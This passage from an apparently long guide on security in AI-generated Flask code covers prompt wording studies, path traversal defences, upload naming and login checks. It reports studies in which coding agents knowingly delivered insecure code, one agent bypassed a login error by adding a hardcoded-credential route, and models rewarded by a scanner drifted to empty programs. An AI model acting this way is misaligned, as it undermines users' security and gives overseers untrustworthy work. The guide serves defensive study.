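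The flaw returned almost twice as often when requests gave detailed instructions. From the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed the technical details more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. The `/img` prompt is this kind of request, since it names the function to call and the path to open. A non-expert who asks for "the picture the visitor picked" might well get safer code.

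Requests can still be detailed. The detailed requests described how to build the feature but left out what would make it safe. Farinha's lists were also detailed, but they stated security requirements, and the code became safer.

The effect of asking for production-ready code depended on the cause of the flaw. When the cause was a hidden security rule, the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs, down from 16. When the cause was an insecure instruction, it returned in 3 of 12 runs, up from 1. Twelve runs is a tiny sample, but it makes sense that a general request for quality wouldn't override a specific request for something unsafe. Asking for a review made no difference for hidden rules, and the flaw returned in 16 of 66 runs with or without it. An agent that misses a rule while writing code may also miss it when reviewing the code.

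Older results on self-review are more encouraging. Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, got their best results with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having the model criticise its code and then improve it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because this procedure is more structured than adding "review your changes" to a request, and the models were much weaker.

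The replay experiment measured only whether one known flaw came back, so a run could count as a success and still contain a different flaw. The 210 runs per version are three repeats each of 70 tasks, which makes small differences, such as 50 against 54, hard to distinguish from chance. In 22% of cases, the three repeats of the same task and wording did not all agree, so a single safe handler is very little evidence that a new wording works.

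### Working code before safe code

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the logs of those runs and found that in 90 of them (21%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or recommendation instead of a fix.

An unstated requirement can't fully explain these cases, because the agent had worked out the requirement for itself. Deng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to agents putting the immediate task first, which they blamed for 274 flaws (23.1%) in the audit. The agent had either built something for a demonstration or removed a protection that was in the way. One agent ran into an error from an application's login service and added a second login route with a fixed username and password. This got around the error, but it also let anyone who found those credentials log in.

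The remaining 344 runs are harder to interpret because the agent may have missed the risk or noticed it without writing it down.

Training that rewards models for code that passes tests may explain both flaws, because ordinary tests miss them, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that when a security scanner alone decides the reward, models drift towards very short or empty programs, because a program that does nothing has no flaws to find.

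Rewarding both security and working code works better, though it can make a model slightly worse at ordinary programming. In one case in the review, security training raised a small model's security score from 69.9 to 90.9 but lowered its score on ordinary programming tasks from 48.3 to 46.1. This doesn't show how much of the insecurity in today's handlers comes from rewarding working code.

### Adding a security paragraph

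Few people want to write out separate security requirements for every handler. An obvious shortcut is to write one paragraph of requirements and add it to every request.

In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build each of six small applications twice, from two requests that were identical except that one ended with a security section. This section was the same for all six applications and covered both path traversal and missing authentication. It required the application to authenticate every request, refuse access by default, and never trust file names from the client.

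After scanning and testing the programs by hand, Andročec confirmed 51 findings in the versions without the section and 24 in the versions with it. All six applications had fewer findings with the section. All 13 of the most serious findings were in the versions without the section, including an upload handler that let visitors write files outside the intended folder and an administrator's log that anyone could read without logging in. Both problems were gone or reduced in the matching version with the section.

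The result is encouraging, but the study is very small. Claude Code built each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck. One person judged all the findings. Andročec applied no significance test and presents the results as a description of these twelve programs.

In a much larger follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, build 400 applications from 100 specifications. A new security paragraph in the prompt reduced the scanners' findings by 35% per application, with little difference between the two agents. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. The small study had found none with its security section, a result that now looks atypical.

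Most of the reduction was in findings such as missing security headers and cookie settings. The paragraph didn't mention file paths, and scanners are poor at finding missing authentication, so the 35% reduction is weak evidence about either flaw. Nobody checked whether the findings were exploitable.

Adding the paragraph to the request also roughly doubled the average number of outside packages per application, from about three to more than six. Some of the JavaScript applications had specifications that involved no users. In 38 comparisons of these applications, the agent added a package for logins or sessions 36 times with the paragraph and 17 times without it. The paragraph asked for password hashing and secure session cookies, which the agents apparently took as features to build. Someone has to keep each extra package up to date. Andročec recommends fitting the requirements to the application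 and naming the libraries to use.

A paragraph that covers file paths may still not be enough. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, placed the same 267 words before 50 programming tasks given to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One rule required the code to resolve any file path built from user input and confirm that it is inside the intended folder. Overall, findings fell from 148 to 23, but in tasks on authentication and access, which included the path traversal tests, they fell only from 19 to 8. Dhuri reports that the remaining defects in this group are open redirects (like the `example.com` case) and path traversal.

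Much of the overall improvement came from rules about money and dates, so the drop from 148 to 23 doesn't show how much file handlers improved. Despite the name of the authentication group, none of Dhuri's nine automatic checks looked for missing authentication. Dhuri also didn't test whether the code worked.

Requirements written for a specific task seem to work better than general ones. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies the risks of a task, then writes code with those risks in mind. On BaxBench, this gave a better balance of security and function than general security instructions, although slightly fewer programs worked. Morkonda and colleagues saw something similar in a single trial. They asked watsonx for code that checks whether a web address responds, and got seven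 lines that an attacker could use to run commands on the server. When they added that the code should "validate and sanitize the input", watsonx wrote 36 lines with proper checks.

Even a clear security instruction may change a small model's reasoning more than its code. In *Decalage* (2026), a two-line instruction more than doubled the security content in four small models' reasoning, but the share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%, so most still had none.

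### Two requests, rewritten

The evidence favours requests that state what must never happen and who may use the handler, and that leave the method to the model unless the person knows a safe one. A plain request for a file handler might read:

> Write a Flask handler for `/img` that takes a file name from the `name` parameter and sends back that image from the `images` folder.

A safer version adds the requirement:

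> Write a Flask handler for `/img` that returns the image named in the `name` parameter from the `images` folder. Visitors can put anything in `name`, including `..` or a full path. The handler must never send a file from outside `images`. Use Flask's own function for sending files from a fixed folder, and return a 404 error if the name leads outside the folder or the file doesn't exist. The images are public, so don't add a login.

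"Never send a file from outside `images`" is better than "check the file name", because a model could satisfy the second by checking only that the name ends in `.png`. The last sentence records a decision about authentication, so a later reviewer can see that the open route is deliberate. It may also keep an agent from adding an unnecessary login system.

For the email handler, the plain request might be:

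> Write a Flask handler for `/change-email` that lets users change the email address on their account.

The word "their" implies that users may change only their own address, but the request doesn't specify how the handler should know whose account it is. A fuller version does:

> Write a Flask handler for `/change-email` that lets users change the email address on their account. Refuse anyone who isn't logged in. Take the account from the login session, never from the form, so users can change only their own address. Check the user's current password before saving the new address. Use the login check this application already has. If you can't find one, tell me instead of making one up.

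A request that said only "users must be logged in" would cover authentication but leave out authorisation, which here means taking the account from the session. The instruction to use the existing check relies on the finding that recent models nearly always apply a guard when one is available. For a whole application, it is easier to require a login everywhere and list the public routes than to list every route that needs protection.

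Neither version guarantees a safe handler. Even with the best wording in the replay experiment, the flaw returned in 11% of runs, and Dhuri's explicit rule about file paths did not eliminate path traversal. The email request covers only one route, so it doesn't fix an older handler that changes the same address without a check. Wording may also matter less in an established project than in a new one. Andročec cites a benchmark of 186 feature requests for existing projects, in which only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. Hints about the vulnerability didn't help.

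Comments that cite a requirement don't prove that the code meets it, either. In one of Farinha's experiments, 27 of 28 programs had comments citing the requirements they were supposed to meet. Farinha could match 202 of these citations to a specific protection. In 192 cases the protection was present in the same file, but that count doesn't show whether it worked.

The longer requests do give a reviewer something definite to test. A request for `/img?name=../app.py` should return a 404 error, and the email handler should refuse a stranger who submits the form. With the plain requests, a reviewer would first have to decide what the handler was supposed to do.

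## Handling file names that come from users

However carefully someone words a request, a reviewer still has to check what the finished code does with file names. The same review works for any handler that reads, sends, saves or deletes a file:

1. Find each file operation. In Python these include `open`, `send_file`, an upload's `save` method, `os.remove` and `shutil.rmtree`.
2. Trace the path back to see whether any part of it comes from a visitor. It may come from the address, a form field, the name of an uploaded file, or a database record that a user filled in earlier.
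3. Work out which folder the handler should stay in, and make sure the visitor can't influence that choice.
4. Find the code that keeps the path inside that folder. It must check the same path that the handler goes on to use.

If no part of the path comes from a visitor, the review can stop at step 2. Otherwise, the last two steps take most of the effort, because a check can look reasonable and still let a visitor reach files outside the folder.

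### Two answers to one prompt

Morkonda and colleagues printed two answers to their `/img` prompt, one unsafe and one safe. The unsafe one is Gemini's handler, shown earlier, which calls `send_file(f"images/{name}")`. It rejects an empty name but puts any other value straight into the path. `send_file` comes from Werkzeug, the library Flask uses to handle requests and files. According to Werkzeug's *Utilities*, `send_file` treats its path as trusted, so developers should never give it a user-supplied path.

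Human programmers have made this mistake in published projects. A batch of vulnerability records from July 2022, including INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31512* (2022) and Tenable's *CVE-2022-31575* (2022), described Flask projects on GitHub that used `send_file` unsafely. Both records list a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ganga, a tool physicists use to manage computing jobs, had the same flaw before version 8.5.10, according to GitLab's *Ganga allows absolute path traversal*.

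IBM's watsonx gave a shorter answer:

```python
def img(name):
    return send_from_directory('images', name)
```

`send_from_directory` takes the folder and the file name as separate arguments and rejects a name that leads out of the folder, so CodeQL reported no path traversal here.

However, this function doesn't do what the prompt asked. It expects an argument called `name`, but Flask passes a handler only the values it finds in the route's pattern, and `/img` has none. For `/img?name=cat.png`, Flask would call `img()` without arguments, Python would raise an error, and the visitor would see a server error instead of the image. A scan for flaws can't reveal this, so someone has to test the function with an ordinary file name as well as a malicious one.

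Reading the name from the query string fixes the handler and keeps it safe:

```python
@app.route("/img")
def img():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return send_from_directory("images", name)
```

Another option is to put the name in the route. Flask's *Uploading Files* uses the route `/uploads/<name>`, which supplies the argument. The image's address then changes from `/img?name=cat.png` to something like `/img/cat.png`, so any page that links to the old address needs updating.

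The choice of pattern also affects security. `<name>` matches only text without a slash, so a visitor can't put `../` in it. `<path:name>` allows slashes, and Flask's source code uses it in the example for `send_from_directory`, as a copy at Supermodel Tools shows. A handler that passes `<name>` to `send_file` may therefore resist `../` by accident, and become vulnerable when someone changes the pattern to `<path:name>` to support subfolders. It may already be vulnerable on Windows, because `<name>` accepts backslashes, which also separate folders there.

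### Working out where a path leads

Suppose the application is in `/srv/app` and its images are in `/srv/app/images`. Each `../` at the start of the file name moves up one folder from `/srv/app/images`.

| Value of `name` | Folders on the way up | File that Gemini's handler opens |
|---|---|---|
| `cat.png` | None | `/srv/app/images/cat.png` |
| `../app.py` | `/srv/app` | `/srv/app/app.py` |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/srv/app`, `/srv` | `/srv/etc/passwd` |
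| `../../../etc/passwd` | `/srv/app`, `/srv`, `/` | `/etc/passwd` |
| `../../../../../etc/passwd` | `/srv/app`, `/srv`, `/`, `/`, `/` | `/etc/passwd` |

Two steps up reach only `/srv`, and the root of the file system is three steps up. Morkonda and colleagues' example attack, `../../etc/passwd`, would therefore lead to `/srv/etc/passwd` on this server. That file probably doesn't exist, so Gemini's handler would return a server error. A tester who tried only that name might conclude that the handler was safe.

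As the last row shows, an attacker doesn't need to know how deep the folder is, because the folder above the root is the root itself and extra `../` steps have no effect. A reviewer can also add more steps than seem necessary, or request a file known to exist, such as `../app.py`.

### Partial fixes that fail

In 79% of the path traversal findings by Morkonda and colleagues, the code sanitized outside input inadequately or not at all. An inadequate check is harder to spot in review than a missing one, because a hurried reader may see the check and assume it works.

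The extension checks described earlier fail because they restrict the type of file a visitor can get but not its location. Requiring a name to end in `.png` stops `../app.py` but still accepts `../private/passport.png`. The upload example in Flask's documentation checks extensions for a different reason, which is to keep users from uploading web pages whose scripts would run in other visitors' browsers.

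A looser check accepts the extension anywhere in the name, so an attacker can put `.png` where it doesn't affect which file the program opens. If the program normalizes the path before opening it, `.png/../../app.py` becomes `../app.py`.

Deleting the dangerous characters is another common attempt:

```python
name = name.replace("../", "")
```

Python goes through the text only once, so it doesn't check the result for a new `../`. In `....//app.py`, it removes the `../` in the middle, and the remaining characters join to form `../app.py`. Repeating the deletion until nothing changes would defeat this trick, but it wouldn't stop backslashes on Windows or a full path such as `/etc/passwd`.

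Tidying up Gemini's handler can expose it to full paths. An experienced Python programmer may replace the f-string with `os.path.join("images", name)`. But `os.path.join` discards everything before a full path, so the new handler is open to `/etc/passwd` as well as to `../`. Python's newer path objects behave the same way, so `Path("images") / "/etc/passwd"` gives `/etc/passwd`.

A better approach is to work out the final path and check where it is, but this code does it wrongly:

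```python
path = os.path.abspath(os.path.join("/srv/app/images", name))
if not path.startswith("/srv/app/images"):
    abort(404)
```

`os.path.abspath` resolves the `..` steps, so the handler refuses `../app.py` and `/etc/passwd`. But if a folder called `images_private` is next to `images`, the name `../images_private/payroll.png` resolves to `/srv/app/images_private/payroll.png`. The handler sends this file because its path begins with `/srv/app/images`, and the test compares characters rather than whole folder names.

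Adding a slash to the end of the prefix closes this gap. Python's `os.path.commonprefix` has a similar problem. It compares paths one character at a time, so for `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a folder in either path. Python's *os.path* documentation calls the function "not secure" for finding a shared folder and recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which returns `/usr`.

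A handler also needs to resolve the `..` segments before it tests the path. Otherwise, `/srv/app/images/../app.py` passes even with the extra slash, because it begins with `/srv/app/images/`.

### Sending and reading from a fixed folder

For a handler that sends files from one folder, `send_from_directory` is usually the best choice. It does three things:

1. It passes the folder and the name to another Werkzeug function, `safe_join`, which combines them if the name stays inside the folder.
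2. It returns a 404 error if the name leads outside, or if there is no ordinary file at the resulting path.
3. Otherwise it calls `send_file` with the combined path.

The visitor gets the same 404 error for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist, so the error doesn't reveal whether the forbidden file exists. The function also handles subfolders, so `cats/tabby.png` works if `images` contains a folder called `cats`.

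Some handlers read a file without sending it, for example to count the rows in a spreadsheet. They can call `safe_join` directly:

```python
from werkzeug.security import safe_join

path = safe_join("/srv/app/reports", name)
if path is None or not os.path.isfile(path):
    abort(404)
with open(path) as report:
    rows = len(report.readlines())
```

`safe_join` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when a name is unsafe. It doesn't raise an error, so the handler has to check for `None`. If the developer forgets the check, the result depends on the next function. `open(None)` fails with an error and exposes no file. `os.listdir(None)` lists the program's current folder, so a handler that displays folder contents would show an attacker the wrong folder.

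The example uses a full path for the folder because the two functions can interpret a relative path differently. Flask's version of `send_from_directory` looks for `images` in the application's own folder. `safe_join` only combines the text, and `open` then looks in whichever folder the server program started from, so code with a relative path may work on a developer's machine and fail on the server.

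According to Werkzeug, `safe_join` checks only the path's text. It doesn't check whether the file exists, what it contains, or whether it is a link to somewhere else.

### The containment check

Python's standard library can also do the job. A containment check first works out where a path really leads and then tests whether that place is inside the permitted folder:

```python
from pathlib import Path

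IMAGES = (Path(app.root_path) / "images").resolve()

def find_image(name):
    path = (IMAGES / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(IMAGES) or not path.is_file():
        abort(404)
    return path
```

`app.root_path` is the application's folder. According to Python's *pathlib*, `resolve` returns a full path with every `..` step removed and every symbolic link followed. `is_relative_to` returns true if one path is inside another. It compares whole folder names, so `images_private` doesn't count as inside `images`.

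For `../app.py`, the slash operator gives `/srv/app/images/../app.py`, `resolve` turns that into `/srv/app/app.py`, and `is_relative_to` returns false, so the handler rejects the name. For `/etc/passwd`, the slash operator discards `IMAGES`, and the handler rejects the result because it is also outside the folder.

Each part of this code is necessary, and a model can easily produce a version that is slightly wrong:

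- **No `resolve` on the requested path.** `is_relative_to` gives `..` no special treatment. It considers `/srv/app/images/../app.py` to be inside `/srv/app/images`, so the check accepts the attack.
- **`absolute` in place of `resolve`.** The names look interchangeable, but `absolute` keeps the `..` steps. This is especially confusing because the older `os.path.abspath` removes them.
- **No `resolve` on the base folder.** If `/srv/app` is a link to the current release in, say, `/srv/releases/42`, the requested path resolves to the real folder while the base still has the link's name. The check then refuses every image. This is a fault but not a security flaw, and ordinary testing will reveal it.
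- **A different path after the check.** If the handler checks `path` but then opens `f"images/{name}"`, it may open a file that it never checked. The function above avoids this by returning the path for the handler to use.

`is_relative_to` also accepts the base folder itself. An empty name or a single dot resolves to `/srv/app/images` and passes that check, but the `is_file` test rejects it. Without the `is_file` test, a handler that deletes folders could delete all the images.

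`send_file(path)` is safe after this check, so a reviewer should object to it only when the path hasn't been checked. `send_from_directory` checks the path and sends the file in one line, which leaves less to get wrong.

`is_relative_to` requires Python 3.9 or later. In older versions, `IMAGES in path.parents` is a close equivalent that excludes the base folder itself.

### When the visitor controls the folder

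`send_from_directory` protects a handler only if the developer chooses the folder. Werkzeug's developers state that the folder must not come from the client. Developers can easily follow this rule in a simple image handler but overlook it in more complicated code.

Pixee, which makes tools that repair code automatically, offers a repair that breaks this rule. The example in Pixee's *Replace unsafe usage of `flask.send_file`* starts with a handler that calls `send_file` on `path/to/{name}.txt`, where `name` comes from the visitor. The repaired code builds the same path, splits it at the last slash, and passes the first part to `send_from_directory` as the folder and the rest as the file name.

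If `name` can contain slashes and a visitor sends `../../requirements`, the whole path is `path/to/../../requirements.txt`. The repaired code splits this into the folder `path/to/../..`, which is the application's own folder, and the file `requirements.txt`. `send_from_directory` checks that the file is inside the folder it received. It is, so the visitor gets a list of the packages that the application uses, just as they would have from the original handler.

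Pixee marks this change "Merge Without Review". The example shows why a reviewer shouldn't approve code merely because it calls the recommended function. A correct repair would use a fixed folder and treat everything else as the name:

```python
return send_from_directory("path/to", f"{name}.txt")
```

The folder can also come from a second field. A photo site might save an upload like this:

```python
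folder = os.path.join(UPLOADS, request.form["album"])
photo.save(os.path.join(folder, secure_filename(photo.filename)))
```

The developer has cleaned the file name but not the album, so a visitor can enter `../static` as the album and put a file among the site's own pages. Usernames cause the same problem if the site keeps each user's files in a folder named after the user and lets someone register as `..`.

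`safe_join` accepts several untrusted parts, so `safe_join(UPLOADS, album, name)` checks both values. A database-assigned number is simpler still, because it can't contain dots or slashes.

When each user has a separate folder, the handler also needs to stop users from reaching each other's files. If user 17's files are in `uploads/17` and the handler checks only that the final path is inside `uploads`, the name `../18/passport.png` passes the check because it leads to user 18's folder, which is also inside `uploads`. The handler should take the user's number from the login session and check that the final path is inside that user's folder, in this case `uploads/17`.

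### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another file or folder. If `images/logo.png` is a link to `/srv/shared/logo.png`, opening the first opens the second.

`safe_join` and `send_from_directory` don't check for links, so they would send the shared logo. The containment check follows the link and rejects the request because `/srv/shared` is outside `images`. Either behaviour can be right. If the site's administrator created the link, visitors are presumably meant to see the logo, and the containment check would break the page.

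If visitors can create links, the stricter check is safer. An ordinary upload form doesn't let them, because it only saves the file's contents under a name. But an archive can contain links, so an application that unpacks uploaded archives carelessly may end up with a link called `holiday.png` that points to `/srv/app/app.py`. `send_from_directory` would then send the application's source code when a visitor requests `holiday.png`. Werkzeug's developers leave it to the application to ensure that the folder's contents are trustworthy.

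Links also complicate hand-written checks. `os.path.normpath` removes `..` steps by editing the text, so it turns `A/foo/../B` into `A/B`. Python's documentation notes that this can change the meaning of a path that contains links. If `foo` is a link to another folder, the operating system follows the link before moving up, so it can reach a different `B`. A handler that checks the edited text but opens the original path could therefore check one file and send another. `os.path.realpath` follows links, as `resolve` does.

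Even the containment check leaves a short gap between checking a path and opening it. Someone who can change the folder during that gap could replace an ordinary file with a link. A visitor can't do this if only the application can write to the folder and it never creates links.

### Naming uploaded files

An upload handler faces a different problem because it creates a file instead of finding one. Flask's documentation recommends `secure_filename`, which rewrites the visitor's file name into a plain one. The documentation gives the example of an upload called `../../../../home/username/.bashrc`. On many Linux systems, `.bashrc` contains commands that run when the user opens a terminal, so an attacker who could replace it might be able to run commands on the server. `secure_filename` changes the name to `home_username_.bashrc`, which is harmless in the uploads folder.

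The function keeps unaccented English letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores. It replaces slashes and spaces with underscores, replaces accented letters with plain ones where it can, removes everything else, and strips dots and underscores from both ends. On Windows it also adds an underscore to reserved device names.

It always returns a name and never refuses one, which leads to several problems:

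- **Empty names.** If the function can't keep any of the characters, it returns an empty string. Joined to the uploads folder, an empty string gives the folder itself, and the attempt to save a file there fails.
- **Damaged names.** For `写真.png` (Japanese for "photo"), it removes the two Japanese characters and then the dot at the front, which leaves `png`. The file has lost its extension, and every PNG with a purely Japanese name gets the same new name.
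- **Colliding names.** `report 1.pdf` and `report_1.pdf` both become `report_1.pdf`. Two visitors may also simply upload files called `cv.pdf`.
- **Lost subfolders.** `cats/tabby.png` becomes `cats_tabby.png`. A handler that applies `secure_filename` before reading a file can't find anything in a subfolder.

Name collisions are the most serious of these problems. In Flask's upload example, saving a file under an existing name replaces the old file without warning, so a visitor who can't write outside the uploads folder can still overwrite anyone else's file in it. *werkzeug.secure_filename*, an older version of the function's documentation, makes the developer responsible for keeping names unique and for generating a random name if the function returns an empty one. The current version still mentions empty results but not uniqueness.

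The server can avoid all four problems by choosing the name itself. In this handler, `remember` stands for code that stores both names in the database:

```python
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/app/uploads")
ALLOWED = {".pdf", ".png", ".jpg"}

@app.route("/upload", methods=["POST"])
def upload():
    file = request.files["file"]
    extension = Path(file.filename).suffix.lower()
    if extension not in ALLOWED:
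        abort(400)
    stored_name = uuid4().hex + extension
    file.save(UPLOADS / stored_name)
    remember(stored_name, file.filename)
    return "Saved"
```

`uuid4`, from Python's `uuid` module, generates a random identifier so long that two files will practically never get the same one. Only the extension of the visitor's file name reaches the file system, and only if it is one of the three on the list. When someone downloads the file, the handler can pass the original name to `send_from_directory` as `download_name`, and the browser will offer to save the file as `写真.png`.

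An application that needs recognisable names on disk can still use `secure_filename`, but it should reject an empty result and refuse to replace an existing file. Opening the new file in Python's `"xb"` mode prevents overwriting, because Python raises an error if the file already exists.

A file with a safe name can still be dangerous. Morkonda and colleagues found that the upload handlers in their study checked at most the name and extension, not whether a file called `report.pdf` was a PDF. None put uploads in a separate folder with restricted permission to run programs, which is a standard defence against dangerous files. Flask doesn't limit upload size unless the developer sets `MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH`.

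### Security fixes for Windows

Since October 2024, Werkzeug's developers have fixed `safe_join` five times because of how Windows treats certain paths. Linux servers were not vulnerable to any of these problems.

| Advisory published | Path that `safe_join` accepted | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | `//server/share` | Access to data outside the folder | 3.0.6 |
| December 2025 | `CON` or `AUX` | A request that never finishes | 3.1.4 |
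| January 2026 | `CON.txt`, or `CON` with a space after it | A request that never finishes | 3.1.5 |
| February 2026 | `example/NUL` | A request that never finishes | 3.1.6 |
| September 2026 | `NUL:` | A request that never finishes | 3.1.9 |

Only the first could have exposed files. On Windows, a path such as `//server/share` refers to a folder on another computer. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-49766* (2024), Python's check for full paths missed such paths before version 3.11, and `safe_join` relied on that check.

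The other four involve device names. Windows reserves names such as `CON`, `AUX` and `NUL` for devices and behaves as if every folder contained them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66221* (2025), `send_from_directory` could open such a device as a file, but reading it would never end. Each request ties up part of the server, so an attacker who sends enough of them could stop the site from responding, though they would learn nothing from it.

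The first fix blocked the plain Windows device names, but Windows also accepts them with an extension or trailing space. Later reports showed that `safe_join` missed the names after a subfolder, and then that a colon at the end got them past the check. GCVE's *Improper Handling of Windows Device Names* rates each of the three problems from 2026 as medium severity, at 6.3 out of 10.

Sites on Windows can fix this by using Werkzeug 3.1.9 or later. Uploads were less exposed because `secure_filename` already prevented writing to device names before the November 2025 fix, according to Werkzeug's *Changes*.

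The repeated repairs are also a reason to prefer the library's function to a filter that a model wrote for one handler. Werkzeug's maintainers needed four attempts to block a short list of names. An application that calls `safe_join` gets each fix by updating Werkzeug, while a filter copied into the application stays unchanged until somebody notices the problem.

### Choosing a function for the task

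Deleting deserves the most caution, since a mistake may be permanent. The safest delete handler accepts the number of a database record instead of a file name, then looks up the name that the server generated when it saved the file. If the handler must accept a name, it can use the containment check with the `is_file` test. Because `resolve` follows links, deleting the resolved path removes the file that a link points to and leaves the link in place.

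A handler that offers only a few fixed documents can accept a public label from the visitor, such as `terms`, instead of a path. It looks up the label in a dictionary of paths the developer wrote and returns a 404 error if the label isn't there.

| Task | What to use | What the developer must still handle |
|---|---|---|
| Send a file that the visitor names | `send_from_directory` with a fixed folder | Links, if visitors can create them |
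| Read a file without sending it | `safe_join` with a fixed folder | A result of `None`, and missing files |
| Send or read from a folder that may contain untrusted links | `resolve` and `is_relative_to`, then `is_file` | Using the checked path, not the original name |
| Offer a few fixed documents | A dictionary of labels and paths | Unknown labels |
| Save an upload | A name that the server generates | The file's type, contents and size |
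| Save an upload under a readable name | `secure_filename` | Empty results and existing files |
| Delete an uploaded file | A record number that leads to the stored name | Whether this user may delete this file |
| Delete a file that the visitor names | `resolve` and `is_relative_to`, then `is_file` | Whether this user may delete this file |

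## Requiring login for sensitive actions

The functions that keep a path inside a folder don't check who sent the request. A delete handler can use them correctly and still let a stranger delete a customer's invoice. Someone has to decide which routes require login, then put the login check where every request to those routes must pass through it.

### Deciding which routes need a guard

The command `flask routes` prints every route in an application, with the methods it accepts and the name of its handler. This list is a better starting point than the site's menus, because visitors can reach a route even if no page links to it. Four kinds of handler normally need a guard:

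- **Changing data**, such as editing a profile or deleting a post. The method isn't a reliable sign, because a developer can write a GET handler that deletes something.
- **Reading private data**, such as orders, messages or exported reports. These are easy to overlook because a request leaves no trace in the data.
- **Administration**, such as managing other people's accounts.
- **Costly work**, such as converting a video or calling a paid language model.

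OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends deciding which operations each type of user may perform on each resource. For a small shop, the result might look like this:

| Route | Stranger | Customer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change an email address | No | Own account | Own account |
| Read an invoice | No | Own invoices | All invoices |
| Generate a product photo with a paid model | No | No | Yes |
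| Delete a product | No | No | Yes |

Every route with "No" in the first column needs authentication. "Own" means that the handler must also check that the record belongs to the logged-in user. Where customers and administrators have different rights, the handler must check the user's role. The table can be included in the request to the model so that these rules are specified in advance.

Some routes have to stay open, including those for login, registration and password reset. Other routes can't require a login but still need protection. For example, a payment company's server may report completed payments by sending requests to an online shop. The server can't fill in a login form, so the shop's handler should verify a signature or secret key instead.

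Whoever approves the code should be able to explain why each open route does not require login. OWASP asks developers to justify each permission they grant rather than allow access by default.

### The published email-change prompt

Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools an email-change prompt that includes the sentence "The user must be logged in to change their email." The prompt also requires the old address, the new address and a password, which is supposed to show that the user owns the old address.

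Morkonda and colleagues printed the login functions from two of the answers. These are the lines that check the password:

```python
# Perplexity
if user and user.password == form.password.data:

# CodeWhisperer
if username in users and check_password_hash(users[username]['password'], password):
```

GPT-4o, which judged the answers, flagged the password comparison in Perplexity's answer as CWE-522 (insufficiently protected credentials), but didn't flag the answer for missing authentication. The comparison succeeds only if the database stores passwords in plain text, so anyone who obtains a copy of the database can log in as any user and try the same passwords on other sites.

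CodeWhisperer's answer uses Werkzeug's `check_password_hash`, which hashes the password from the form in the same way as the stored one and compares the results. The database then holds only a hash, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password, so the registration handler must store the output of `generate_password_hash`, not the password itself.

These answers differ in how well the application authenticates people when they log in. Neither printed function changes an email address, so they don't show whether the email handler requires a login. CodeWhisperer's function stores the username in the session and redirects the browser to the email page, but the redirect doesn't protect that page. The page's own handler, or code that runs before it, must check the session.

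The printed code therefore can't confirm GPT-4o's verdict on Perplexity's answer. Morkonda and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o flagged CodeWhisperer's answer for missing authentication.

The password condition is also easy to implement wrongly. If a handler checks the logged-in user's password but uses the old address in the form to find the account to change, a customer could enter their own password with someone else's address and change that person's account. This code has a login check, a password check and a field for the old address, so a reviewer ticking off the prompt's conditions could approve it.

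### A description that leaves out login

The following request is an invented example that keeps the email task but drops the login and the password:

> Write a Flask handler for `/change-email`. The user provides their old email and new email. If an account has the old email, change it to the new one.

The handler below is also invented. It does everything the request describes. As before, `find_user` and `save` stand for database code.

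```python
@app.route("/change-email", methods=["POST"])
def change_email():
    user = find_user(request.form["old_email"])
    if user is None:
        abort(404)
    user.email = request.form["new_email"]
    save(user)
    return "Email changed"
```

This handler has the same flaw as the earlier `change_email`. The 404 error is a second, smaller problem because strangers can use it to learn which addresses have accounts.

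Flask has no built-in login system, so the fix has to add one. The Flask-Login extension keeps track of who has logged in. The developer writes a function that loads a user from the ID in the session, and the login handler calls `login_user` after checking the password. Other handlers can then use `current_user`, which represents whoever is making the request.

Flask-Login also provides the decorator `login_required`, which checks whether the visitor has logged in before the handler runs. If not, it redirects them to the login page, or returns a 401 error if the developer hasn't set one.

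A login check alone would still let one customer change another's address, so the repaired version also takes the account from the session:

```python
@app.route("/change-email", methods=["POST"])
@login_required
def change_email():
    password = request.form["password"]
    if not check_password_hash(current_user.password_hash, password):
        abort(403)
    current_user.email = request.form["new_email"]
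    save(current_user)
    return "Email changed"
```

The form no longer needs the old address. Without that field, the visitor cannot choose which account to change, and the handler always checks the password of the account it changes.

### Asking for the password again

The repaired handler asks for a password even though the user has already logged in. A valid session shows only that someone logged in with this browser at some point, and another person may be using it now.

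Flask-Login offers a partial remedy by marking a session as not fresh if it was restored from a "remember me" cookie, which logs people back in after they close the browser. `login_required` still accepts such a session, but `fresh_login_required` sends the user to a page where they must enter their credentials again. Flask-Login's documentation recommends `fresh_login_required` for changing an email address, and says an application should always ask for the current password before changing it.

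A login can still count as fresh hours later. If someone logs in each morning and leaves the browser open, a colleague who uses the unlocked computer in the afternoon will pass the freshness check. Asking for the password in the form stops the colleague from completing the action.

Requiring the visitor's current password also stops forged requests from hostile websites, as in the AVideo case, because such a site can't supply it. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* gives this as one reason to require current credentials before changing sensitive account details.

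Some users log in through another company, such as Google, and have no password on the site. The application can send them through that login again and then call Flask-Login's `confirm_login`, which marks the session as fresh.

A further precaution for email address changes is to contact the old address. *Double-confirmation on email change*, an issue in GitLab's own tracker, describes an attacker who controls a victim's browser, changes the address, and then takes over the account through the "password forgotten" feature. It suggests sending a confirmation link to the old address. However, people who have lost access to that mailbox could then never change their address. A notice to the old address avoids this problem, but it only warns the owner after the change.

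### Checking who owns the record

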